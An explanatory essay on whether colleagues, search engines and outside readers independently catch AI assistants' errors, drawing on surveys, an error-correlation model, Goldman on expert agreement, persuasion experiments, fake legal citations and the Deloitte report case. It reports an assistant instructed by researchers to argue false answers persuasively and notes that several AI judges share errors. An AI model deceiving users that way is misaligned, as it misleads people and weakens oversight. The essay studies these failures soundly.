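# Human expertise networks as an independent check on AI answers

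## What makes a second opinion independent, and why that matters

An AI assistant is a chatbot or similar system that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language. People ask it the kinds of questions they used to ask other people, such as how to word a contract clause, why a program crashes, or whether a symptom calls for a doctor. A person's expert network consists of the colleagues, professional contacts and communities they can ask, along with those who see their work and can object to it. These people answer questions and also catch mistakes, including mistakes that came from somewhere else. An AI assistant can take over the answering, but it is less clear what would then expose its mistakes. This matters to the individual user and to oversight, meaning people's ability to judge what an AI system does and to correct or stop it, because people have to notice an error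 before they can correct it.

One argument holds that relying on a single assistant for everything takes this protection away. It has four steps:

1. People who use an AI assistant often cannot see its errors for themselves.
2. Other people reveal those errors, by giving a different answer or by objecting to the result.
3. Sending every question to one AI assistant removes those people from the process.
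4. Other AI systems do not replace them.

Someone could accept part of this argument and reject the rest. Users might be better at spotting errors than assumed here, or colleagues might be worse. People might ask the assistant first and still show its answer to a colleague. A second assistant from a different company might do the colleague's checking at lower cost.

Users may not notice an assistant's errors on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants relied more on accurate assistants than on always-wrong ones only when they received information about correctness that came from neither the assistant nor their own impression. Experienced people can catch errors that other users miss. When Anthropic (2025), which makes the assistant Claude, interviewed 53 of its own engineers and researchers,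 a security engineer described one of Claude's proposed solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", a problem that only someone with judgment and experience would have recognised. Adding more AI models may not replace this human check. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

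### How far questions have moved from colleagues to AI

In the largest survey on the subject, MyIQ, a company that runs intelligence tests and cognitive training, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in ten regions in June and July 2026. According to FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers*, 74% of those who regularly use AI now ask a chatbot questions they would previously have asked a colleague. Fifty-nine percent ask colleagues for a second opinion less often than before, and 48% say spontaneous conversations during the workday have become less frequent.

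The 59% figure is the most relevant to the argument because employees who have stopped seeking second opinions lose a check on the chatbot's answer that those who ask a colleague afterwards still have. Both figures are shares of people, not questions, so someone who redirected a few spreadsheet queries counts the same as someone who redirected everything.

They are also self-reports from people comparing their present habits with their memory of past ones. MyIQ cautioned that the findings "do not establish that AI use directly weakens workplace relationships".

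Other surveys give quite different figures for how often people ask AI first. *Why ask a colleague when you can ask Claude?*, in Canadian HR Reporter, describes an ELMO Software survey of 1,068 Australian employees in the first half of 2026. Only one in seven turn to AI for work advice before asking a manager or colleague, while 42% go to a person first and 44% say it depends on the task. The business-services marketplace Clutch put the share who ask AI first at 45% among 669 US workers in October 2026. Part of the gap is probably because Clutch, like MyIQ in its headline figures, counted only regular users of AI.

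MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026), a round-up of this material, points out that the Clutch answers are hard to reconcile, because 90% of the same workers say they collaborate with coworkers at least as much as they did before AI. They may hold as many meetings as before while asking fewer small questions, but the survey doesn't show whether this is so. Embarrassment about asking another person had led 76% to take a work question to AI on at least one occasion, so in some of these cases AI did not replace a colleague's check.

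Anthropic's study of its own staff suggests the same trend as MyIQ's survey, but it has the same weakness and a much smaller sample of 132 people. Staff had begun to ask Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues, and one senior engineer said junior people now came with questions less often. According to MindLounge, about half of the interviewees noticed no change in how their team worked together. The direction of change among heavy users seems fairly clear, but its size is unclear without a count of actual messages and conversations inside a company before and after AI arrived.

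### How often both sources are wrong

Suppose a person gets an answer from an AI assistant and then asks a colleague the same question. The colleague can correct the assistant's answer only when the assistant is wrong and the colleague is right. How often that happens depends partly on how good the colleague is and partly on whether the two tend to make mistakes on the same questions. A second source is an independent check if its mistakes don't tend to fall on the same questions as the first source's. Both sources will still sometimes be wrong on the same question, but no more often than would happen by chance.

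Let p1 be the share of questions on which the assistant is wrong and p2 the share on which the colleague is wrong. Let r be the error correlation, a number that is 0 when the errors have no link and 1 when the two sources make exactly the same errors. The share of questions on which both are wrong, the joint error, is then

joint error = p1 p2 + r √(p1(1−p1)) √(p2(1−p2))

The product p1 p2 is how often both sources would be wrong by chance alone, just as two dice sometimes both show a six. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a source's record varies between right (scored 0) and wrong (scored 1). The whole second term is the extra overlap that comes from the link between the errors. Gorbett and colleagues use this identity for pairs of AI models that judge whether claims are true, but it holds for any two sources that can be right or wrong, including people.

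If an assistant is wrong on 10% of questions, a colleague is wrong on 20%, and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of questions. The colleague is right on the other 8% that the assistant gets wrong, or 80% of the assistant's errors, which makes them a very good check despite being wrong twice as often. A correlation of 0.5 between their errors adds 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.06 to the joint error rate, so both are wrong on 8% of questions. The colleague is then right on only 20% of the assistant's errors and is a poor check, although neither source has become less accurate.

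The user, of course, never observes the joint error, only whether the two answers match. For yes/no questions the same numbers give the chance that the assistant is wrong once the user has heard the colleague:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Colleague right when the assistant is wrong | Assistant wrong, if the two agree | Assistant wrong, if they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 80% | 2.7% | 31% |
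| 0.25 | 5% | 50% | 6.3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 20% | 9.3% | 14% |
| 0.5625 | 8.75% | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |

The assistant's answer has a 10% chance of being wrong before the user asks anyone else. Agreement from an independent colleague cuts that to under 3%, but agreement from a colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the assistant's barely lowers it. Even when the colleague is independent (top row), the assistant is right in 69% of disputes because the colleague is less accurate, so an objection is a reason to recheck the answer but not enough to show that it is wrong.

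In this example the correlation cannot go above about 0.67. At that correlation, the colleague makes every error the assistant makes and some others, and the joint error rate is at its maximum, which is always the error rate of the more accurate source. Gorbett and colleagues give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both sources would be wrong on 0.5% of cases if their errors were independent and on 5% if their errors overlapped fully, a tenfold difference with no change in either source's accuracy. We can therefore tell rather little from two sources' accuracy about how well one checks the other.

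Because of this ceiling, as assistants improve, even a low correlation can mean that a colleague shares most of the assistant's errors. If the assistant errs on 1% of questions and the colleague on 20%, a correlation of 0.2 means the colleague shares almost all of the assistant's errors. This could happen because the few questions a very accurate assistant gets wrong may well be hard ones, which the colleague may find hard too. The ceiling also means that a correlation measured on one pair of sources does not carry over directly to a pair with different error rates.

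A checker can get worse by making more mistakes of their own or by sharing more of the assistant's. If the colleague's skills fade through reliance on AI and their error rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but their errors remain uncorrelated with the assistant's, they are still right on 60% of the questions the assistant gets wrong. If their error rate stays at 20% but the correlation rises to 0.5, they are right on only 20% of those questions. In this example, sharing the assistant's errors does more harm than a considerable loss of skill. If the user consults the colleague on only half of the questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, all these shares halve.

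Independence does not make up for being wrong too often, however. A colleague who answers by tossing a coin is fully independent of the assistant but useless as a check. A second AI model that errs on 10% of questions, with a correlation of 0.5, would be right on 45% of the assistant's errors. An unlinked colleague who errs on 20% of questions would be right on 80% of them, but one who errs on 60% would be right on only 40%. Similarly, Gorbett and colleagues point out that choosing a more diverse AI overseer may bring a higher error rate, so the total overlap in errors need not shrink.

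When a question has more than two possible answers, comparing two sources can reveal an error even if both are wrong. Suppose a contract requires six weeks' notice, the assistant says four and a colleague says eight. The disagreement shows the user that something is wrong. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers always match, so the user gets no such warning. The number of questions both sources get wrong is therefore an upper limit on the number of errors the comparison misses. It misses only those where both give the same wrong answer, which is likely when they learned a mistake from the same place.

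### Condorcet's theorem and shared causes of error

Independence matters in the same way when there are many opinions. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes between two alternatives, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its modern form, which assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with three voters and about 98% with nine. But if all the voters repeat what one of them read, the majority is right only 80% of the time, however many voters there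 are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people's judgments can be dependent even when they do not influence one another, for instance when they vote in secret. People who never speak to each other may have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, and even the heat or noise in a room can impair everyone's judgment at once. If one person errs, it is more likely that the shared evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others err too. An AI assistant that everyone in an office consults would be a shared cause of this kind, since two colleagues could each pass on the same mistake in good faith without having discussed the question.

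Statisticians can try to repair the premise of independence by holding the shared causes fixed. Given the same evidence and circumstances, voters who do not influence one another err independently. But the other premise, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, can then fail. Some evidence is misleading, such as the testimony of a convincing liar, and most people judging from it are wrong more often than right. Adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of nine has only about a 27% chance. Asking more people therefore protects against errors that vary from person to person, but not against an error invited by the question itself or by a source everybody trusts.

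### When agreement adds no evidence

Condorcet's theorem concerns how often a group is right, but a person deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know how much more to believe it once a second source agrees. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked on this problem for novices, who cannot judge the subject matter themselves and have to decide which supposed expert to trust. He objects to deciding by the number of experts who agree, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, yet a novice who has heard from the guru learns nothing new from a follower. Similarly, a rumour does not become more credible when a fourth person repeats it, if all four took it uncritically from one source.

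Goldman then makes the point with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. What matters is a ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how probable it would be if the claim were false. When experts X and Y both accept a claim, the ratio is a product of two factors. One is the ratio for X's acceptance alone. The other is

P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is true) / P(Y accepts, given that X accepts and the claim is false)

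For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and Y's agreement changes nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

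In the worked example, which uses yes/no questions, a colleague whose errors are uncorrelated with the assistant's agrees with it 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement is therefore four times as likely when the assistant is right, and it raises the odds that the assistant is right from 9:1 to 36:1. At a correlation of 0.5, that factor of 4 drops to about 1.08. At 0.5625, the last row of the table, the colleague agrees 87.5% of the time whether the assistant is right or wrong. Neither their agreement nor their disagreement then changes the odds, even though they are right on 80% of all questions and disagree with the assistant on one in eight.

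On this view, the number of people on each side does little by itself to show which side is right. Goldman gives the example that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice with some idea of how the two groups form their beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. A smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on each other.

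Some philosophers dispute this. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who has no evidence of a link between two experts may assume by default that they are independent, and so may give weight to the number of experts who agree. Goldman replied that people in one field very commonly take their views, directly or indirectly, from some third expert or group, and that novices have good reason to know this. His reply looks stronger in a workplace where most people consult the same AI assistant. David Coady's *When experts disagree* goes further, arguing that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The objection is more plausible if the followers tried several gurus and kept the one who proved right most often, because their loyalty is then evidence that the guru is reliable overall.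 Similarly, if fifty colleagues settled on one AI assistant because it served them well, their choice gives a newcomer a reason to trust it in general, but no further reason to trust any particular answer.

Zach Barnett frames the test in terms of prediction, arguing that if one could have known for certain in advance that two people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one of their beliefs alone. A user can apply this version without any probabilities by asking whether a colleague could have come back with a different answer. A colleague who was going to type the question into the same assistant and read out the reply could hardly have done so.

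Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's agreement adds evidence. The second expert may reach the conclusion without relying on the first, like an eyewitness who stood on another corner or a scientist who ran a separate experiment. Or the second expert may start from the first one's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and agree only after finding that those objections fail. This second way is important for AI because it means a colleague who has already seen the assistant's answer can still serve as a check, provided the colleague makes a real effort to find errors and is able to recognise them.

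When the second expert disagrees, the novice has to choose between them. Goldman thinks that past track records may be the novice's best guide, but he sees a puzzle in using them, because someone who cannot judge the experts' answers today could not judge their earlier answers either. The solution is that some questions become easy with time. Almost nobody in 2000 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A user can build up a record of an AI assistant's answers in the same way, provided they eventually learn which answers were right.

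## Experiments with an AI assistant that is always wrong

A user can keep such a record only if they can find out which answers were right. In four experiments, Jones and colleagues tested what people do with and without that information. Participants took advice from an assistant that was right every time, half the time or never. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. Those correct answers are outside feedback, because they came from neither the AI nor the participant's own impression.

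### Five conversations with an adviser

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half the questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. In one, participants had to choose which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The researchers wanted questions that people would often get wrong and would have plenty to say about. Students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

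Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. The researchers told it to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Over the first four conversations, it established a record of being always, sometimes or never right. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers. They had warned participants in the instructions that the adviser "may not always be correct".

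The first experiment gave feedback to all 123 students, and the second gave none to its 128. Both ended on a question the student had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random, and in the last conversation the assistant had to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident about (95% confidence on average). The table shows the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

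| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant did no worse for giving four wrong answers in a row. In the third experiment, the always-wrong assistant even did slightly better than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but with about 50 students in each group, this difference could easily be chance. With feedback, the always-right assistant did much better. Giving up a well-founded answer because a machine gives a different one is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own knowledge suggests it is wrong. This bias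 also affects physicians.

In the third experiment's last conversation, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in every condition, so 67% of the students who had seen it succeed four times let it talk them out of a correct answer. They had some reason to switch, because feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong, while the assistant had been right about all four. Among students who never saw that record, only 38% switched. Feedback on past answers therefore protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but it may make them less wary of occasional mistakes by one that is usually right. Most assistants people use at work are usually right, so a good track record does not replace a check on the particular answer.

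Even the protection against a bad assistant was incomplete. On a question with two options, an adviser known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the user can pick the other answer. Yet 61% of the unsure students in the first experiment followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

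Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this well, since students who got no feedback trusted every assistant about as much as students with feedback trusted the good one. The third fits less well, because the good assistant did much better when students got feedback than when they didn't.

### Doubting a claim without doubting the adviser

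Students without feedback did notice some of the errors. In the early conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the false one. But they did not become wary of the always-wrong assistant even after resisting several of its false claims, and by the last conversation it was as persuasive as the other. In the second experiment, students without feedback also rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally.

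Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That conclusion may need outside confirmation.

The design also removed a clue that users often have in practice, which is how often the assistant agrees with them. The assistant agreed with each student in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, whatever its accuracy. The always-wrong assistant agreed with the two answers the student had got wrong, so without feedback it looked just as agreeable as the always-right one. At work, such an assistant would contradict a competent user on most things they knew well, and the user might grow suspicious sooner. Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people can judge an adviser's quality without feedback, apparently by noticing how confidently the adviser agrees with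 them.

How much that clue helps depends on what the user already knows. Across all four experiments, the advantage of arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% confident in their first answer, and close to nothing among people who were 50% confident. People mostly ask an assistant about things they are not sure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

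### Human advisers and the limits of the experiments

The fourth experiment replaced the AI with a person for some participants. Of the 386 American adults recruited online, 263 made decisions and the rest served as human advisers. The AI adviser was now GPT-5. Everyone received feedback, and every adviser was right either always or half the time. Decision-makers ended up with the adviser's answer in 83% of conversations with the AI and 65% of conversations with a human. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what the decision-maker already thought. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, decision-makers ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

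This is weak evidence of how people would treat a knowledgeable colleague. The human advisers were other participants. The researchers told them which answer to defend, and 48% of the time it was not the one they had given themselves. Even when they argued for the correct answer, they made false statements, such as "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall", in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

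Being less persuasive may have made the human advisers' success a better sign that they were right. In the last conversation, human advisers won 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, while GPT-5 won 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. In Goldman's terms, a person was about twice as likely to convince someone when right as when wrong, and the AI only about 1.2 times as likely. The experiment was too small to establish that human advisers and GPT-5 differ in this respect.

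No participant could ask another person about an AI answer, so the experiments do not test whether a colleague's objection would have helped. The feedback appeared on the screen immediately and was always correct, whereas a colleague may be slow, unsure or mistaken. The feedback also came after the participant had settled on an answer, so it could improve only later decisions, while a colleague who reads a draft can prevent the error.

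There are other reasons to be careful with the percentages. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, the questions were unusually hard, and all five conversations took place in a single session. An assistant instructed to argue for falsehoods may also be more or less convincing than one that makes ordinary mistakes.

Nobody earned anything for a correct answer either, so participants may not have tried very hard. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how much financial incentives matter. They asked about small visual details in films, which their AI almost always got wrong, and let people decline to answer. In one of their five experiments, with 843 participants, rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced requests for AI advice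 from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. The share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the roughly 27% that people got right without AI. With money at stake, people declined to answer 41% of the time without the AI and 8% of the time with it.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) paid people and gave them feedback on each question, but a faulty AI still lowered their accuracy. Feedback and motivation both help, but neither makes people reliable judges of an assistant.

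### Where users get feedback

Nothing in these experiments requires the feedback to come from a colleague. Outside feedback can also be a program crashing, a payment bouncing, or a cited document turning out not to exist. A stranger can provide it too, as an academic did with a report by the consultancy Deloitte.

The best evidence on how ordinary users check AI answers comes from *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026). In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. An open question asked whether respondents check AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter described comparing the result with other sources, most commonly search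 engines and websites. A few compared several AI tools. Some mentioned asking a person, but the paper doesn't report how many.

Because the question was open-ended, these numbers include only the checks people thought to write down. Someone who always looks things up may have answered just "yes". Checks by colleagues are especially easy to miss, since someone whose manager reads every draft may not think of that as checking AI output. Many respondents also used AI for personal tasks, where there may be no colleague to ask. The survey shows that many users have a source of feedback other than people, but it cannot show that people matter less than search engines as a source.

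The second step of the argument, that other people reveal an assistant's errors, is therefore too narrow, because colleagues are only one of several sources of the outside feedback users need. Someone who stops asking colleagues but opens every cited source may be better protected than someone who asks a colleague for a quick opinion.

However, a search engine is not always a separate source. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that search engines increasingly show AI-generated summaries by default. A user who checks a chatbot's answer with a search engine but reads only the summary has consulted a second AI. For an independent check, the user needs to open a page that someone wrote without AI.

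### Errors that look normal

People also need a reason to look something up. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% said they check when a result seems suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they already know. The researchers warn that such users may skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are hard to detect. If an assistant makes ten mistakes and four of them look odd, a user who checks only the odd ones can find at most four. They may then conclude that AI mistakes look odd, because they never learn about the other six.

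Some survey answers suggest how this could happen. One respondent had checked results at first but had "become more trusting" after using AI for an extended period. That is sensible if the early checks were thorough and found few errors, but a user who checked only what looked wrong would come to trust the AI just as much while missing most of its errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on information search with a chatbot, found that when the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to end up with the right answer, while those who knew more about chatbots were more likely to.

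Lawyers encounter both kinds of error. An invented case is easy to expose, because a search for it finds nothing. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), an interview study of American public defenders, one participant said that legal research tools with built-in AI gave reasonable-sounding answers that cited real cases, but the cases did not support the principle in question. This error is harder to catch because it can be found only by reading the case, and someone who had already confirmed that the case existed would have no reason to read it.

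Colleagues have an advantage over a search engine here because they can object without being asked. Even a user who suspects nothing will learn of a mistake if a colleague sees the result, recognises the error and says so.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested how often people with relevant experience recognise such mistakes. Twelve raters with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria, from 1 to 5, first alone and then with access to an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. The raters knew that the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had altered its scores. They clearly disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points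 off.

The raters rarely changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. But each rater had already scored the video alone, so keeping that score was often the right response to a planted error. A more serious problem is that the raters' doubts would have gone largely unrecorded if the researchers had not asked about them. In an office, a colleague who doubts an AI answer but doesn't say so doesn't help the person relying on it.

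In the same study, the AI also caught a mistake in a video on cell division, which placed the copying of DNA in prophase I, when it happens earlier, before division begins. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation when they scored the video alone, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. The AI can thus correct people as well, although a user would still need some way to tell which of them was right.

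### Who notices first

The most direct test of the argument would record who or what first revealed each error in a large set of real AI errors, but no such study appears to exist. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether users doubt, check and rely on AI answers. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, far fewer measured doubt or checking directly, and field studies were rare. An experiment that records only the final decision cannot show what alerted the user.

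Court filings come closest, because judges often describe in writing how a false citation was discovered. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations. They note that when the person filing a document does not check it, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, opposing lawyers often point out the fake cases and judges sometimes find them. In a trademark dispute described in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations.

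Opposing lawyers do not always catch these errors. The UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes an appeal in which the judges noticed at least three cases that appeared to be fictitious and ten more that misrepresented the law while preparing for the hearing. One of the judges asked the opposing lawyer why he had not raised them. That lawyer had a professional duty to read the brief closely and a client who stood to gain from the errors, so he had a stronger reason to check than most colleagues would.

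In these examples a person flagged a possible error, but a legal database usually settled whether there was one. Software can do part of this work. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to legal search tools, and it found 84% of the citation errors they had planted, but it also raised many false alarms and found only 53% of the wrong page references. It fell short partly because it lacked access to the records themselves, as do people who represent themselves in court without a subscription to a commercial database.

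Nobody has yet counted who first noticed the errors in the court cases. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,434 decisions worldwide by mid-May 2026. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, analysed 114 American cases from it, but grouped errors reported by opposing counsel with errors the court found itself. Separating them would be a useful start, but even a complete count would miss any false citation that got past both lawyers and the judge.

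## The Deloitte report and the academic who found its errors

In August 2025 Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that a report by the consultancy Deloitte cited works that did not exist. The Australian government had commissioned and published the report, and later released part of its correspondence with Deloitte under freedom-of-information law. That correspondence shows what officials checked before publication and why they missed the invented works.

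### How the errors got into the report

In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and IT system that penalise unemployed people who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. The contract was worth A$439,142 (Graell, 2025, *Deloitte returns thousands of dollars to the Australian government*). Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department released it on 14 August, the date of its *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025). Many news stories wrongly give July as the month of publication.

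Six footnotes in Deloitte's report cited a non-existent book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Deloitte also credited her with a second non-existent book, and another scholar, Carolyn Adams, with a non-existent article. It attributed two sentences to a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) explained that the court's orders contain neither the sentences nor the paragraphs that Deloitte cited as their source. The case had ended in orders agreed by both sides, so there was no judgment to quote.

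Deloitte explained in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released, that its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system running on OpenAI models, just before delivering the report. They used them to shorten a summary of the *Amato* case and to complete and format the citations. The employment department had approved a different AI tool, for analysing computer code. When Deloitte corrected the report, it told the department that it had added a disclosure about this approved tool, which was not the source of the errors.

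### Who read the report before Rudge

Deloitte's own staff had the first chance to catch the errors. According to the September letter, they reviewed the AI output and corrected some mistakes but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two statements don't make clear whether staff reviewed the output carelessly or skipped part of the review.

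Officials checked the draft next, and on 1 July, three days before the deadline, one of them emailed Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released. Nine concerned broken web links in the footnotes and three concerned page numbers. Someone had evidently clicked through the links, but the citations of the invented books and article had no links, so this check could not expose them. The department then had the final report for almost six weeks before publishing it, and nothing in the released emails suggests that anyone there doubted a source during that time.

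The department was also poorly placed to judge the work. If it could readily have assessed the legal scholarship itself, it would have had less need to pay for a review.

Experts outside government read the report for its findings. The chief executive of ACOSS, Australia's national council of welfare organisations, said it "confirms what we already knew". One footnote cited a 2021 ACOSS policy brief that officials later could not find. ACOSS could have searched its own files for the brief, but people who agree with a report's conclusions have little reason to check its footnotes.

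### What Rudge knew

Rudge read a passage that credited Burton Crawford with a book outside her field. He had never heard of the book, so he told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination "or the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

Most readers would not have heard of the book either, but they could have inferred almost nothing from that. Suppose Rudge would recognise 95% of his colleagues' real books on welfare law. He would fail to recognise 5% of the real books and all of the invented ones, so a title would be 20 times as likely to be unfamiliar to him if the book were invented than if it were real. This is Goldman's ratio. An official who would recognise only 1% of the real books would fail to recognise the other 99%. For that official the ratio is about 1.01, so an unfamiliar title is almost no reason for suspicion.

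Rudge told Graell that he then knocked on colleagues' doors to ask whether the titles were theirs. Patrick writes in *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI* that Rudge contacted the Australian Financial Review because he had also noticed Deloitte using colleagues' work to support conclusions at odds with it. By the time the newspaper wrote to the department on 22 August, Burton Crawford had confirmed that neither book existed.

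Confirming the suspicion took much less specialist knowledge than forming it. After the newspaper's enquiry, officials checked each reference and could not find about ten works besides those Rudge had first reported. They could have made the same searches in July, but they had no outside information that something was wrong, like the students who received no feedback in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

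Even this line-by-line check missed a discrepancy. The officials marked citations of an article by the welfare-law scholar Terry Carney as accurate in both Deloitte's final report and its companion statement, although the two documents listed different journals for it. They had found the article each time but apparently had not compared all the details.

### How the correction followed

The department demanded an answer from Deloitte the same day. Deloitte sent a list of replacement references that evening and assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about the false court quotation, which was in the main text. The department then told Deloitte to check every reference and citation in the report.

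On 8 September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI was behind the errors, although Deloitte had assured the finance department otherwise. The department also asked for the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid the A$97,587, about 22% of the contract. The department published a corrected report on 3 October, six weeks after the newspaper's first enquiry, and replaced it with another corrected version in February 2026.

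Deloitte maintained that none of this affected its findings and that the AI tools had garbled citations of real sources. If so, the real sources should support the claims in the text. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of the book chapters that Deloitte offered as replacements, told the Australian Financial Review that the new references did not support one claim and might support two others only in a general way. Burton Crawford agreed and was not convinced that Deloitte had simply cited the wrong publications. Their objections don't prove that AI wrote the passages, since a consultant could have written them first and looked for sources afterwards.

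The replacement chapters exist, so searching for their titles cannot settle this kind of dispute. Someone has to know what is in them, just as someone has to know whether a real court case supports the principle a lawyer cites it for. The outsiders had less success in challenging citations of this kind. The newspaper had also pointed out that Deloitte cited an article by Carney in support of a recommendation, although he had argued in the article against excessively restrictive welfare conditions. Deloitte corrected the article's title but dismissed the conflict as "largely academic". In October, academics were still calling citations in the republished report irrelevant, according to a summary of the Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte AI Scandal* (2025).

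The report's main conclusions may still be sound. Rudge hesitated to call the whole document illegitimate because other evidence agreed with its conclusions, according to *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*.

### Three conditions for detection by outsiders

Rudge could expose the errors because the report was public, he read it and had the knowledge to recognize them, and he could object in a way that Deloitte could not ignore.

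The department held the final report for almost six weeks without noticing the invented works, but once it was published, outsiders exposed them within eight days. An AI assistant's answer in a private chat has no outside readers unless the user shows it to someone, whereas members of an online community can publicly correct an answer posted there.

It was partly luck that one of the readers had the right knowledge. If the AI had attributed the invented book to a scholar whose work Rudge did not follow, he might have missed the error. His knowledge was useful because he had gained it from years of reading and from colleagues, independently of the AI and Deloitte. Language models tend to invent titles that sound right, and these are likely to fool anyone who judges a reference by how it looks. Two reviewers who both judge this way will tend to miss the same errors.

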